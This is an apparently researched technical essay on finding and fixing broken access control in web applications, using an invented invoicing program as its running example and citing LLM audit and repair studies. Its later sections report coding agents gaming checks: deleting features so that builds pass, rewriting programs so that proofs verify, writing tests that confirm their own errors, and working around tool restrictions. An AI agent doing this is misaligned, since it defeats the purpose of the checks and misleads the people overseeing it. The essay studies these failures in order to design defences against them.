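Other habits are only statistical. If nearly every caller of a function checks its result for failure, the few that don't are suspicious. For n places where a habit could apply and e places that follow it, Engler and colleagues ranked the exceptions by this score:

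```
z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)
```

The score rises with the share of code that follows the habit. When that share is above 90%, the score also rises with the amount of code. The researchers read the reports from the top of the list and stopped when too many were wrong. Of the reports they read about missing failure checks, 195 were real faults and 37 (16%) were false alarms. These figures don't measure how many faults the method missed.

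The score shows how the method might treat the export page. These program sizes are invented.

| Functions that return an invoice | Functions that compare accounts | z |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 7 | −0.2 |
| 50, after agents copy the export function ten times | 39 | −2.8 |

The export page stands out in the program with 40 functions, but one exception in a program with eight is weak evidence of a fault. The third row is more worrying for teams that use agents. Engler and colleagues assumed that programmers are usually right, so the common pattern is the correct one, but when agents copy a faulty function, the fault becomes more common and each report of it moves further down the list. A team could guard against this by inferring the rules from an older, reviewed version of the code. Engler and colleagues suggest comparing a stable routine with its earlier versions to check that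 later edits keep the rules implied by the old code.

#### Comparing what each role can reach

Sun and colleagues built a tool that infers a program's intended access rules from the links it shows to different users. Developers often show the link to an administrators' page only to administrators but forget to protect the page itself.

1. The developers list the starting pages and the values that mark each role, such as a session setting that is true for administrators. This took at most ten lines for each application.
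2. For each role, the tool follows every link that the pages would show to that role, and collects the pages it reaches.
3. It treats a page as privileged if administrators' links lead there and ordinary users' links don't.
4. It analyses each privileged page as if an ordinary user had typed its address. If the page would produce output of the same approximate size and the same redirections as for an administrator, the tool reports it.

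The tool finds pages that administrators can reach through links but ordinary users cannot, and reports any that an ordinary user can still open.

The researchers tested nine versions of seven PHP applications. Of 129 privileged pages, the tool correctly cleared 119 and flagged the other ten. Eight of those had real faults, four of them previously unknown. One false alarm was a page that let anyone reset an administrator's password but sent the new password only to the administrator's email address. Most applications took under two minutes to analyse, and the slowest took about 13.

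These are good results for so little configuration. However, the researchers chose applications with known vulnerabilities, though some were of other types. One of the eight faults was in an installation page that ordinary links did lead to, so they had to add it to the privileged set by hand. The tool also missed links that scripts create in the browser, and such links are far more common today than in 2011.

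In the invoicing program, this method would catch an agent that added a refund page for staff and hid the link from customers but left out the access check. It would not catch the fault in the export page, because it compares whole pages and the fault is in which invoice the page returns. Dana and the rival bakery's bookkeeper have the same role and see the same links, so the method finds no difference between their sets of pages.

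The table pairs rules for the invoicing program with the closest check that a build could run.

| Rule | Nearest mechanical check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every path to an invoice passes a login check | `auth.verify` dominates the query | A login check where the page needed an ownership check |
| Customers see only their own invoices | `check_owner` dominates every return of an invoice | A check on the wrong invoice, or a wrong comparison inside `check_owner` |
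| New functions follow the access habits of old ones | Rank exceptions to the common pattern | Small programs, and faults that have become the pattern |
| Only staff can open staff pages | Compare the pages that each role's links reach | Faults between customers with the same role, and pages without links |
| A refactor leaves login unchanged | Compare function pairs with a solver, or replay recorded requests | Code the solver can't model, and requests nobody recorded |
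| Failed logins don't reveal who is a customer | Compare the responses for a known and an unknown address | Differences in timing, and leaks through other pages |
| Each login message works once | Send the same message twice in a test | Two servers that keep separate lists of used values |

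## Using a model to work out the missing access rule

Somebody new to the invoicing company could work out from the code who may see an invoice. The older functions in `billing` compare the account on an invoice with the customer's. The export function doesn't, which looks like a mistake. A language model can read the same code, so some researchers think it can check unwritten access rules. Sceptics doubt that its guesses are reliable enough to judge a change, and worry that it will treat whatever the code already does as the rule.

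### From the code to a request that should fail

*ABSENTIA* gives a model a fixed procedure for auditing a web application route by route. A route is an address combined with an action, such as reading or deleting. On the invoicing program, the audit would go like this.

1. *Profile the program.* An agent looks through the folders, the list of outside libraries and the imports, and reports which web framework, database and login system the program uses. It also works out whether the program separates users by ownership of records, by ranked roles, or by both.
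2. *Map the routes and guards.* Two agents independently write search patterns for the way this program declares routes, reads requests, identifies users and queries the database. Ordinary pattern matching then builds a graph that links each route to the code behind it and the checks in front of it.
3. *State what each route must guarantee.* An agent takes one route at a time, reads its code and follows the calls into other modules. For the export page it might write, "Customers can export only their own account's invoices."
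4. *Find the code that enforces the guarantee.* Here there is a login check but no comparison of accounts.
5. *Look for a request that breaks it.* The agent describes a request that the program would accept and the guarantee forbids, such as Dana asking to export invoice 1042.

If the agent finds such a request, it reports the guarantee, the relevant lines, the request and the harm it would do. It can't just report that some code looks suspicious. But the agent never runs the program, so it is only predicting what the request would do.

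A final stage checks for faults that arise only when two routes are combined. For example, one route might let customers upload a file under any name, while another sends out any file in the same folder. Each route can look harmless alone, but together they let a customer decide what the company's site sends to other people.

The procedure excludes attacks on authentication itself, such as forging a session or abusing a password reset. It would probably not address a 30-day session limit either.

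### Thirty published faults

The researchers tested the procedure on their benchmark, BAC-Bench, which contains 30 access faults that 25 open-source projects disclosed from July 2025 onwards. The projects have a median of 220 routes. For each fault, the researchers audited both the faulty version and the fixed version.

The audit found 19 of the 30 faults. It also reported two of those in the fixed versions, so only 17 count under the stricter test. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep averaged 213 reports per audit. The table shows what each part of the procedure added for the same model, MiniMax-2.5.

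| How the model worked | Faults found, of 30 | Average reports per audit | Reports a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to explore the repository | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| One route at a time, with guarantees and requests | 19 | 77 | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from making the model read every route. When it was free to explore, it used an average of 59 of the 200 turns allowed, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the task as finished.

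Asking for both a guarantee and a request that breaks it cut the number of reports by a third, but it is unclear whether this also made them more accurate. A security researcher reviewed a sample without seeing the second model's answers, and confirmed 42% of the sampled reports from the full procedure and 43% of those from the simpler version.

Of the 11 faults the audit missed, three were on routes missing from the graph. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't report the fault. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, reported 22 of the 27 faults on routes in the graph, against 19 for MiniMax-2.5, a gain small enough to be chance. It recovered none of the three missing routes, since a stronger model doesn't help with code that the graph leaves out.

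### The cost of checking every change

An audit cost a median of $44 (range $2 to $316), or about 20 cents a route. That is cheap for a yearly review, but a company that merged 100 pull requests a week and audited each from scratch would pay $4,400 a week at the median price.

To avoid this, *ABSENTIA* records the files each verdict was based on and the files those import. After a commit, it keeps the verdict if none of those files has changed, and otherwise reads the route again. For the median commit in the benchmark, it kept 37% of its verdicts. It kept at least 70% for nine of the 30 commits and none for eight, because those eight each changed a file that most of the routes relied on. Reuse didn't noticeably hurt detection, since the second audits found 21 of the 30 faults.

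In the invoicing program, an edit to one page of `web` would probably leave most verdicts in place, while an edit to `auth` would require rereading nearly every route. Module boundaries therefore reduce the work this kind of checking takes. But if somebody removed a row-level policy through the database console, no file would change, so the old verdicts would stay in place.

### Repairing a fault without a written rule

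Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, asked models to fix access faults rather than find them. Their benchmark, also called BAC-Bench, has 46 faults from six applications, none of which appears in the other BAC-Bench. The models received a description of each fault and how to exploit it.

Let P(q) be the decision the company intends for a request q, and C(q) the decision the code makes. A program can be wrong in two ways:

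```
too open:    P(q) = refuse   but   C(q) = allow
too strict:  P(q) = allow    but   C(q) = refuse
```

A successful repair blocks requests that exploit the fault and still allows legitimate ones. The researchers wrote two tests for each fault. For unauthorised reading, the first test put a unique marker in the victim's record, sent the attacker's request and looked for the marker in the response. The second checked that a legitimate user could still do the same job.

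| What the models had | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| The files that the official fix changed, and one attempt | 38% |
| The same files, with error messages if the patch didn't apply | 51% |
| Error messages, and freedom to open any file in the repository | 66% |
| Claude Code, the best agent | 79% |

The first three figures are averages over eight models. The 38% understates how well the models diagnosed the faults, because more than a third of the first attempts failed due to formatting errors such as a wrong line count. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 30% to 75% with the two simple supports, close to the 79% it reached inside Claude Code.

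Liu and colleagues examined why patches failed. Of the 2,735 that applied and built, 23% got the access rule wrong or incomplete, 18% implemented the check unreliably, 11% left some of the affected operations unprotected, and 6% put the check in the wrong place. Some patches had several of these problems. Inferring the intended policy was the most common difficulty, even when the models already had information about the attack. Among the 810 patches that failed a test, 588 preserved normal use but left the attack open, 169 stopped the attack but locked out legitimate users, and the other 53 left the attack open and also disrupted normal use.

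The projects' own developers also made mistakes. Five of the 46 official patches failed at least one test. One came from OpenEMR, a medical records system that had let patients open each other's appointments. The patch searched for the requested appointment in the patient's own list and treated the position it found as a yes or no. The first position is 0, which PHP treats as "no", so the patch refused patients the first appointment on their list. OpenEMR took nearly two years to correct the mistake.

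In Apache InLong, a data-processing system, the official patch protected three operations but not a related one called `forceDelete`, which remained unprotected for another three years. Several models protected it without being asked.

### Whether the judge should block a merge

Anyone setting up a merge gate needs to know how often a judge is right about a single change. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides usable figures from a comparison of several detectors on 69 pairs of endpoints (functions that answer requests), each before and after a real repair. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, flagged 91.9% of the faulty versions and 12.3% of the repaired ones.

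Suppose, as an invented example, that developers and agents make 1,000 changes to the invoicing program's pages, and that 10 of them (1%) introduce an access fault. Then

```
real alarms    =   10 × 0.919  ≈    9
false alarms   =  990 × 0.123  ≈  122
share false    =  122 / 131    ≈   93%
```

The next table repeats the calculation for two other detectors. FLINT is the researchers' own tool, which ranks its reports.

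| Detector | Real faults flagged, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 9.2 | 122 | 93% |
| Codex | 9.7 | 227 | 96% |
| FLINT, all definite reports | 8.5 | 269 | 97% |
| FLINT, highest-ranked reports only | 4.8 | 45 | 90% |

These shares are much lower than the 51% of reports confirmed in the audits of whole programs, but the figures are compatible because a whole program contains every access fault that has built up over the years, while a single change usually contains none. For half of Claude Code's alarms to be real, about 12% of changes would have to be faulty. A team might reach that rate if its agents leave out checks as often as those in DryRun's tests did.

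The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, since newly repaired code may not resemble ordinary code. FLINT flagged 27% of the repaired endpoints but 49% of the 786 endpoints in five complete applications. Some of the endpoints in those applications had real faults, but Yang and colleagues read 24 of the highest-ranked reports and found only eight that described a real or plausible fault of any consequence.

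If each alarm takes ten minutes to read, the 131 alarms take about 22 hours, or about two and a half hours for each real fault. The warnings are worth that time because they can help avoid a leak of customers' invoices. But blocking every flagged change would hold up 122 sound changes and risk the same fatigue as constant permission prompts.

The judge's answer can also change from one run to the next. *ABSENTIA* audited eight of the smaller projects five times each, and the verdict on the known fault varied for two of them. A developer could get past a gate based on this verdict by running the check again.

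A reviewer can also block a faulty pull request for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that accepted a saved run's identifier from the user's browser without checking that the run belonged to the current project. An automated reviewer blocked it, but for a problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left one project's data open to another. On 14 pull requests that lacked a guard or an ownership check, the researchers' tool and CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, each blocked nine, but the researchers' tool identified three times as many of the actual faults as CodeRabbit did.

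It is better to treat the judge's reports as warnings and block a merge only when a test confirms one. Each report from the route-by-route audit includes a request, which a program can send to a test copy of the invoicing system. The program logs in as Dana, requests invoice 1042 and checks the response for a marker placed in the rival's invoice, as in the repair study. If the response contains the marker, the program blocks the merge. If the database filters the invoice out, the report was a false alarm and nobody has to read it.

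Some requests will succeed because the company means to allow them, as when Priya opens a client's invoice. A person has to judge those, but a question like "should this accountant see this invoice?" is quick to answer. The team also needs a test copy with a user for every role, which takes some work to maintain.

Whichever arrangement a team chooses, it should not treat a change as approved just because the judge reports no faults. The audit missed 11 of 30 known faults, so it can't replace the security team's approval on protected code, and neither can Copilot's approval.

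### When the existing code is wrong

The strongest objection to this approach is that the model learns the rule from the code it is supposed to check. If none of the functions in `billing` compared accounts, a model might reasonably infer that the company treats invoices as shared documents.

A model can also be taken in by a check that looks right. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform, where any user could delete another user's access token, a credential that programs use to log in. The same mistake in the invoicing program would look like this:

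```python
record = {"number": number, "account": user.account}
if not may_view(user, record):
    refuse()
return fetch_any_invoice(number)
```

`may_view` is supposed to compare the account on the invoice with Dana's. But the first line copies Dana's own account into the record, so the comparison succeeds for every invoice. When the researchers showed the original code to a model and asked for faults, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check. Claude Code and Codex, which could explore the whole repository, found the fault.

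FLINT deals with this by limiting what the model decides. It accepts the model's judgement about which operations need protection, but uses a separate program, with no model in it, to verify that they are protected. The model lists each place where an endpoint reads or changes stored data, and the checks that seem to protect it. The program then traces every value in a check back to the logged-in user, the request or a stored record. In the code above, nothing passed to `may_view` comes from the stored invoice, so the program rejects the check.

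The researchers gave FLINT 2,926 false claims that some piece of code was a valid check, and none led it to accept an operation known to be unprotected. They also used it to find 112 previously unknown faults in popular applications. In 41 of these, the program checked the wrong object. However, FLINT distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one in only 63% of pairs, against 80% for Claude Code, largely because its strictness kept it from verifying some genuine repairs.

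Even a proved check may enforce the wrong policy. FLINT can establish that `may_view` receives the real invoice, but not that the function's rule is the one the company wants. It partly addresses this by comparing related endpoints. In a Mattermost plug-in, the code for deleting or editing a comment checked that the user owned it, but the code for restoring a deleted comment didn't. This comparison, like ranking exceptions to a common pattern, stops working once most of the related code has the same fault.

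### Keeping confirmed rules as tests

A team can limit the problem by having a person confirm each inferred rule once and then storing it as tests. Suppose the model proposes that customers can export only their own account's invoices. The security team adds the exception for accountants and approves four cases:

| Logged in as | Invoice to export | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, account 12 | 1041 (account 12) | allow |
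| Dana, account 12 | 1042 (account 31) | refuse |
| Priya, whose clients include account 12 | 1041 (account 12) | allow |
| Priya, whose clients don't include account 31 | 1042 (account 31) | refuse |

Later changes have to pass these tests, even if a model would by then infer a different rule from the code. If agents gradually removed every account comparison in the program, the second test would still fail. The tests that expect "allow" matter too, because an export page that refused everybody would pass the other two.

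Skipping the confirmation can produce tests that require the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 pull requests from three scientific Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the bad tests still required the fault several commits later. The model revised its tests until they passed on the faulty code, which makes this outcome more likely, and access rules may behave differently from numerical code. But a test written from the faulty export page could easily require that Dana receive invoice 1042, and then fail once somebody repaired the page.

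Models can draft the cases quickly and cheaply. In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote an access policy from a repository's code, comments and documentation, and another wrote requests with the expected decisions. This took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per repository. Human reviewers judged 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of the requests correct, so a team with 100 requests might expect three to nine mistakes. A person can read 100 requests in an afternoon, starting with those where the policy and the expected decision disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models work from the same material and can make the same mistake.

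Some questions about access rules can't be answered from the repository. In one bookshop application that Mostofa and colleagues studied, publishers could see only their own books, but a comment in the code let a publisher called Dante open one of William's books. A model can find this exception and write a test for it, but only somebody at the bookshop can say whether Dante should still have access.

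Stored tests for the invoice page don't protect a new export page. The build could use the route map to find new routes that return customer data, and fail if any of them lacks a test that requires the program to refuse a request. A model could draft the missing test and the security team could confirm it, which takes much less time than reviewing all of `billing`. The export page would fail the build first because it had no such test, and again after the test was added, because the program would give Dana invoice 1042 instead of refusing her request.

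## When an agent passes the check and defeats its purpose

Suppose the build now tests whether Dana can export the rival bakery's invoice. The export page fails this test, and a developer asks the agent to get the build passing. The agent could add the missing comparison of accounts, or it could delete the export page. Either change stops the leak and makes the build pass, but if the agent deletes the page, customers can no longer export their spreadsheets.

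Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated while missing its purpose. People disagree about how far it undermines automatic checks. One reason to trust a pass as much as before is that a check gives the same answer whoever wrote the code. But teams also used to rely on assumptions about the author. A programmer who had spent a week on the export page was unlikely to delete it to satisfy a test, so few teams wrote a test to confirm that the page still existed.

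### Repairs that removed the feature

*Fixed or Deleted?* measured how often agents pass a check while defeating its purpose. Its author, Laura Wynter, has a commercial interest in the results because she works for CodeAssure Labs, which sells the checker used in the experiment.

The experiment used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. The researchers planted 31 rule violations in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct. One violation was a data-handling module that imported code from a web page. Claude Code worked on each pull request five times per setting with each of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 (the largest).

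- *Alone.* The agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems.
- *With findings.* The checker gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. It also reported when a file that the pull request had added was missing. The agent could have a second session if problems remained.
- *With findings, deletion check off.* The checker no longer reported missing files, but everything else stayed the same.

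A run counted as a repair only if the violation was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

| Model | Setting | Repaired | Feature removed, of 125 runs | Violation gone by any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Alone | 26% | 13 | 38% |
| | Findings, deletion check off | 54% | 19 | 86% |
| | Findings | 69% | 7 | 91% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 46% | 31 | 72% |
| | Findings, deletion check off | 70% | 29 | 97% |
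| | Findings | 90% | 2 | 96% |
| Fable 5.1 | Alone | 45% | 44 | 80% |
| | Findings, deletion check off | 85% | 17 | 100% |
| | Findings | 93% | 0 | 100% |

Working alone, the largest model removed the feature most often, in 44 of 125 runs. On pull requests that broke an architecture rule, it did so in 24 of 45. The violation was usually in a newly added file, so deleting that file was the quickest way to get rid of it. Scoring only whether the violation was gone would have put Fable ahead of Sonnet, 80% to 72%, although they made about the same number of real repairs.

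Telling the agent where the violation was didn't reliably prevent deletion. With the deletion check off, Sonnet removed the feature about as often as it did alone, and Haiku did so more often. Turning the check on raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's eight-point gain could be due to chance. Fable kept more features with the check on, but nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile, and the agents had no compiler to test them.

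The overall gains from findings (from 26% to 69%, 46% to 90% and 45% to 93%) are harder to interpret because the agents with findings also had a narrower instruction and could have a second session. The figures therefore do not isolate the effect of the findings. Unlike in the ContextCov experiment, the checker that gave the feedback did not score the results, though the same team wrote the scoring program.

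Nine free analysis tools, including Semgrep and Pylint, together found eight of the 31 violations. Rust's own build tools found six of those eight, partly because they reject cycles between packages. CodeAssure's checker found all 31, at least in part. But the researchers had given the checker each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted violations broke, while the free tools ran with standard settings. The difference therefore shows the value of writing down a project's rules, which a team can also do for several of the free tools.

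### Removing a check from inside a file

The deletion check looked for missing or empty files, so it couldn't detect when an agent removed a feature from inside a file. Wynter found 21 such cases among the Python repairs. The pull request had added a validator (code that rejects bad data) that relied on a forbidden import. The agent deleted the validator and kept the file, which satisfied the import rule but left nothing to reject bad data.

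The same thing could happen to an access check. Suppose the export function in `billing` calls a function in `web` to compare accounts. The import check fails, because `billing` must not import `web`. If the agent deletes both the import and the comparison, the build passes, and so does a test in which Dana exports invoice 1041. But Dana can now also export the rival's invoice 1042, and no customer is likely to complain.

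### Proving a different program

Agents can also defeat the purpose of a mathematical proof. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) gave models a finished program and a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They asked the models to add the annotations the verifier needs, such as statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. The models sometimes changed the program instead.

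In one example, a loop moved through a list of length `n`, and the model changed the line that set its starting position:

```
original     b := a + 1
rewritten    b := a
```

The model wrote an annotation stating that `b` never exceeds `n`. This is false in the original program when `a` equals `n`, because `b` then starts at `n + 1`. The model made it true by changing the starting position. The verifier accepted the new program, but that proved nothing about the original.

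Banerjee and colleagues prevented this by comparing the two versions. Their tool removes the annotations from the model's version and requires the rest to match the original exactly:

```
accept only if   strip(new) = original
           and   the verifier accepts new
```

The tool uses Dafny's parser to identify the annotations, because the simpler checks in earlier research missed some changes. The experiments used two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper doesn't report how often these models changed the program. Newer models may do so less often, but the comparison takes so little effort that it is worth keeping anyway.

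The invoicing company therefore needs to do more than give the security team control of the specification. If the agent's job is only to prove that `get_invoice` is safe, the build should also confirm that the function hasn't changed. But an exact comparison won't work for a repair to the export page, because the repair has to change the code.

### Pairing each rule with a test of the feature

The company can require two tests for each repair, as Liu and colleagues did. A feature test confirms that the program still does its job, and a rule test confirms that it follows the rule while doing so. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design for 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, with rules based on real code-review comments. In one task, the program had to raise an error when someone saved an unsupported type of data, and the rule required the error message to name the type.

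Each task also has two reference patches:

| Patch | Feature test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | passes | **fails** |
| Correct | passes | passes |

The non-compliant patch shows that a program can work and still break the rule, and that the rule test detects this. The correct patch shows that a program can pass both tests. The researchers rejected any task whose patches didn't produce these results.

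Four models then received the tasks with the rules stated in words. They produced 644 patches that passed the feature test, but 221 of these (34%) failed the rule test. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67 failures among 227 working patches. Stating the rule raised the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that complied from 55% to 70%.

On *SecureVibeBench*, another benchmark that scores correctness and security together, the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure in only 23.8% of tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

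The invoicing company could write this pair of tests for the export page:

```python
def test_customer_can_export():
    file = export(user="dana", invoices=[1041])
    assert DANA_MARKER in file

def test_other_accounts_stay_private():
    file = export(user="dana", invoices=[1041, 1042])
    assert RIVAL_MARKER not in file
```

The markers are unique pieces of text in the two test invoices. The second test requests both invoices, so it also catches a page that checks only the first. A correct page can either refuse the whole request or leave out invoice 1042.

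| Version of the export page | Feature test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership check | passes | **fails** |
| Ownership check on the first invoice only | passes | **fails** |
| Page deleted | **fails** | passes |
| Page refuses everyone | **fails** | passes |
| Ownership check on every invoice | passes | passes |

The original faulty page can serve as the non-compliant patch. If the rule test passes on that page, something is wrong with the test. For example, the test database may not contain invoice 1042. The team should repeat this trial whenever it changes the test.

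An import rule needs a feature test too. When the agent removes the forbidden import of `storage` from the home page, a test should confirm that Dana still sees the five latest invoices. A test of the access rule should also run, in case the agent removed an ownership check along with the import.

Even paired tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and agents may not look beyond those cases. In one of Wynter's pull requests, four calls to a function had the same fault, but the checker reported only one. Given that report, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four calls every time without the report. A study by He and colleagues also found that models did relatively poorly on rules that required a repair to cover more than the reported case. The three stronger models satisfied such rules in only 46% to 63% of their working patches.

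The team should therefore put the general rule, such as "customers may export only their own account's invoices", in the failure message, along with an instruction to look for other code that breaks it. They should also test each way of exporting invoices, since fixing the spreadsheet download might leave a separate PDF download unprotected.

### Keeping the rules and tests out of the agent's reach

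Tests are weak evidence if the agent can rewrite them to match its mistake. In one task from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, an agent using the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone, and the test passed. An existing test file failed and revealed the mistake.

Agents should still write tests, because these can help them find faults as they work. But the merge should depend on tests that the agent can't change. He and colleagues discarded any changes that agents made to the benchmark's test files before scoring their patches, and Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only. The invoicing company could set up its build in a similar way:

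1. Take the program code from the agent's branch.
2. Take the approved tests, import rules, baselines and lists of exemptions from the main code, replacing any versions on the branch.
3. Run the checks on a server that the agent doesn't control.
4. List the pages, functions and tests that the agent has removed, and ask a person to confirm each removal.

The fourth step should compare the agent's work with the version it started from. The export page isn't in the main code yet, so a comparison with the main code would not show that the agent had deleted it.

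The security team must approve any new tests a change needs before the build uses them, as with other rule files. The same applies to the feature test for a new page. A developer who writes or approves that test before the agent starts has a record of what the page is supposed to do.

In Wynter's experiment, the deletion check raised the average cost of a change by 13% to 42%, mainly because agents needed a second session more often. Even so, Sonnet with all the findings cost $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for Fable working alone, and made twice as many real repairs. These figures exclude the cost of the checker's licence.

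### Intent, habit or an incomplete instruction

An incomplete instruction explains some of the deletions. It told the agents working alone to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, but it did not require them to keep the feature, so deleting a faulty new file literally complied. When the checker reported missing files, Fable's removals fell from 17 to none, which suggests that the agent could usually find a better repair when it had to.

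But a clearer instruction isn't always enough. The models in SWE-Gate had the rule in writing, and a third of their working patches still broke it. In nine runs, an agent removed a feature despite the deletion check. In six of those, the checker had reported the removal, but the agent didn't restore the feature.

Agents may delete features more out of a habit of making changes when asked for a review than to get past a check. Wynter's five correct pull requests contained no violations, yet agents working alone edited the code in most runs, and Fable deleted the feature in five of 25. Wynter suggests that more capable agents may be more willing to take large actions, such as removing code, but didn't test this.

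A similar tendency appears outside code repair. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Training may contribute to this. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

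The code repair experiments recorded what the agents did, but the agents' intent is harder to establish. The same deletion could result from a misunderstanding, a learned habit or a deliberate choice to satisfy the check at the user's expense. Asking the agent doesn't reliably reveal which one applies. Anthropic warns that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

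Why the agent wrote the code that way makes little difference to the merge gate. The feature test fails if the export page is gone, and the rule test fails if Dana receives invoice 1042.

The cause matters more for what the company does besides testing. If the instruction was incomplete, a developer can add that the feature must keep working and that the agent should stop and report any conflict it can't resolve. If the cause is a habit from training, the company can't remove it, but it can repeat its tests on each new model before giving that model access to `billing`. In case the agent acts intentionally, the company can keep some test cases private so that the agent can't write code that fits only those cases. The company can still tell the agent which rule it broke without showing it the accounts and invoice numbers in the final test.
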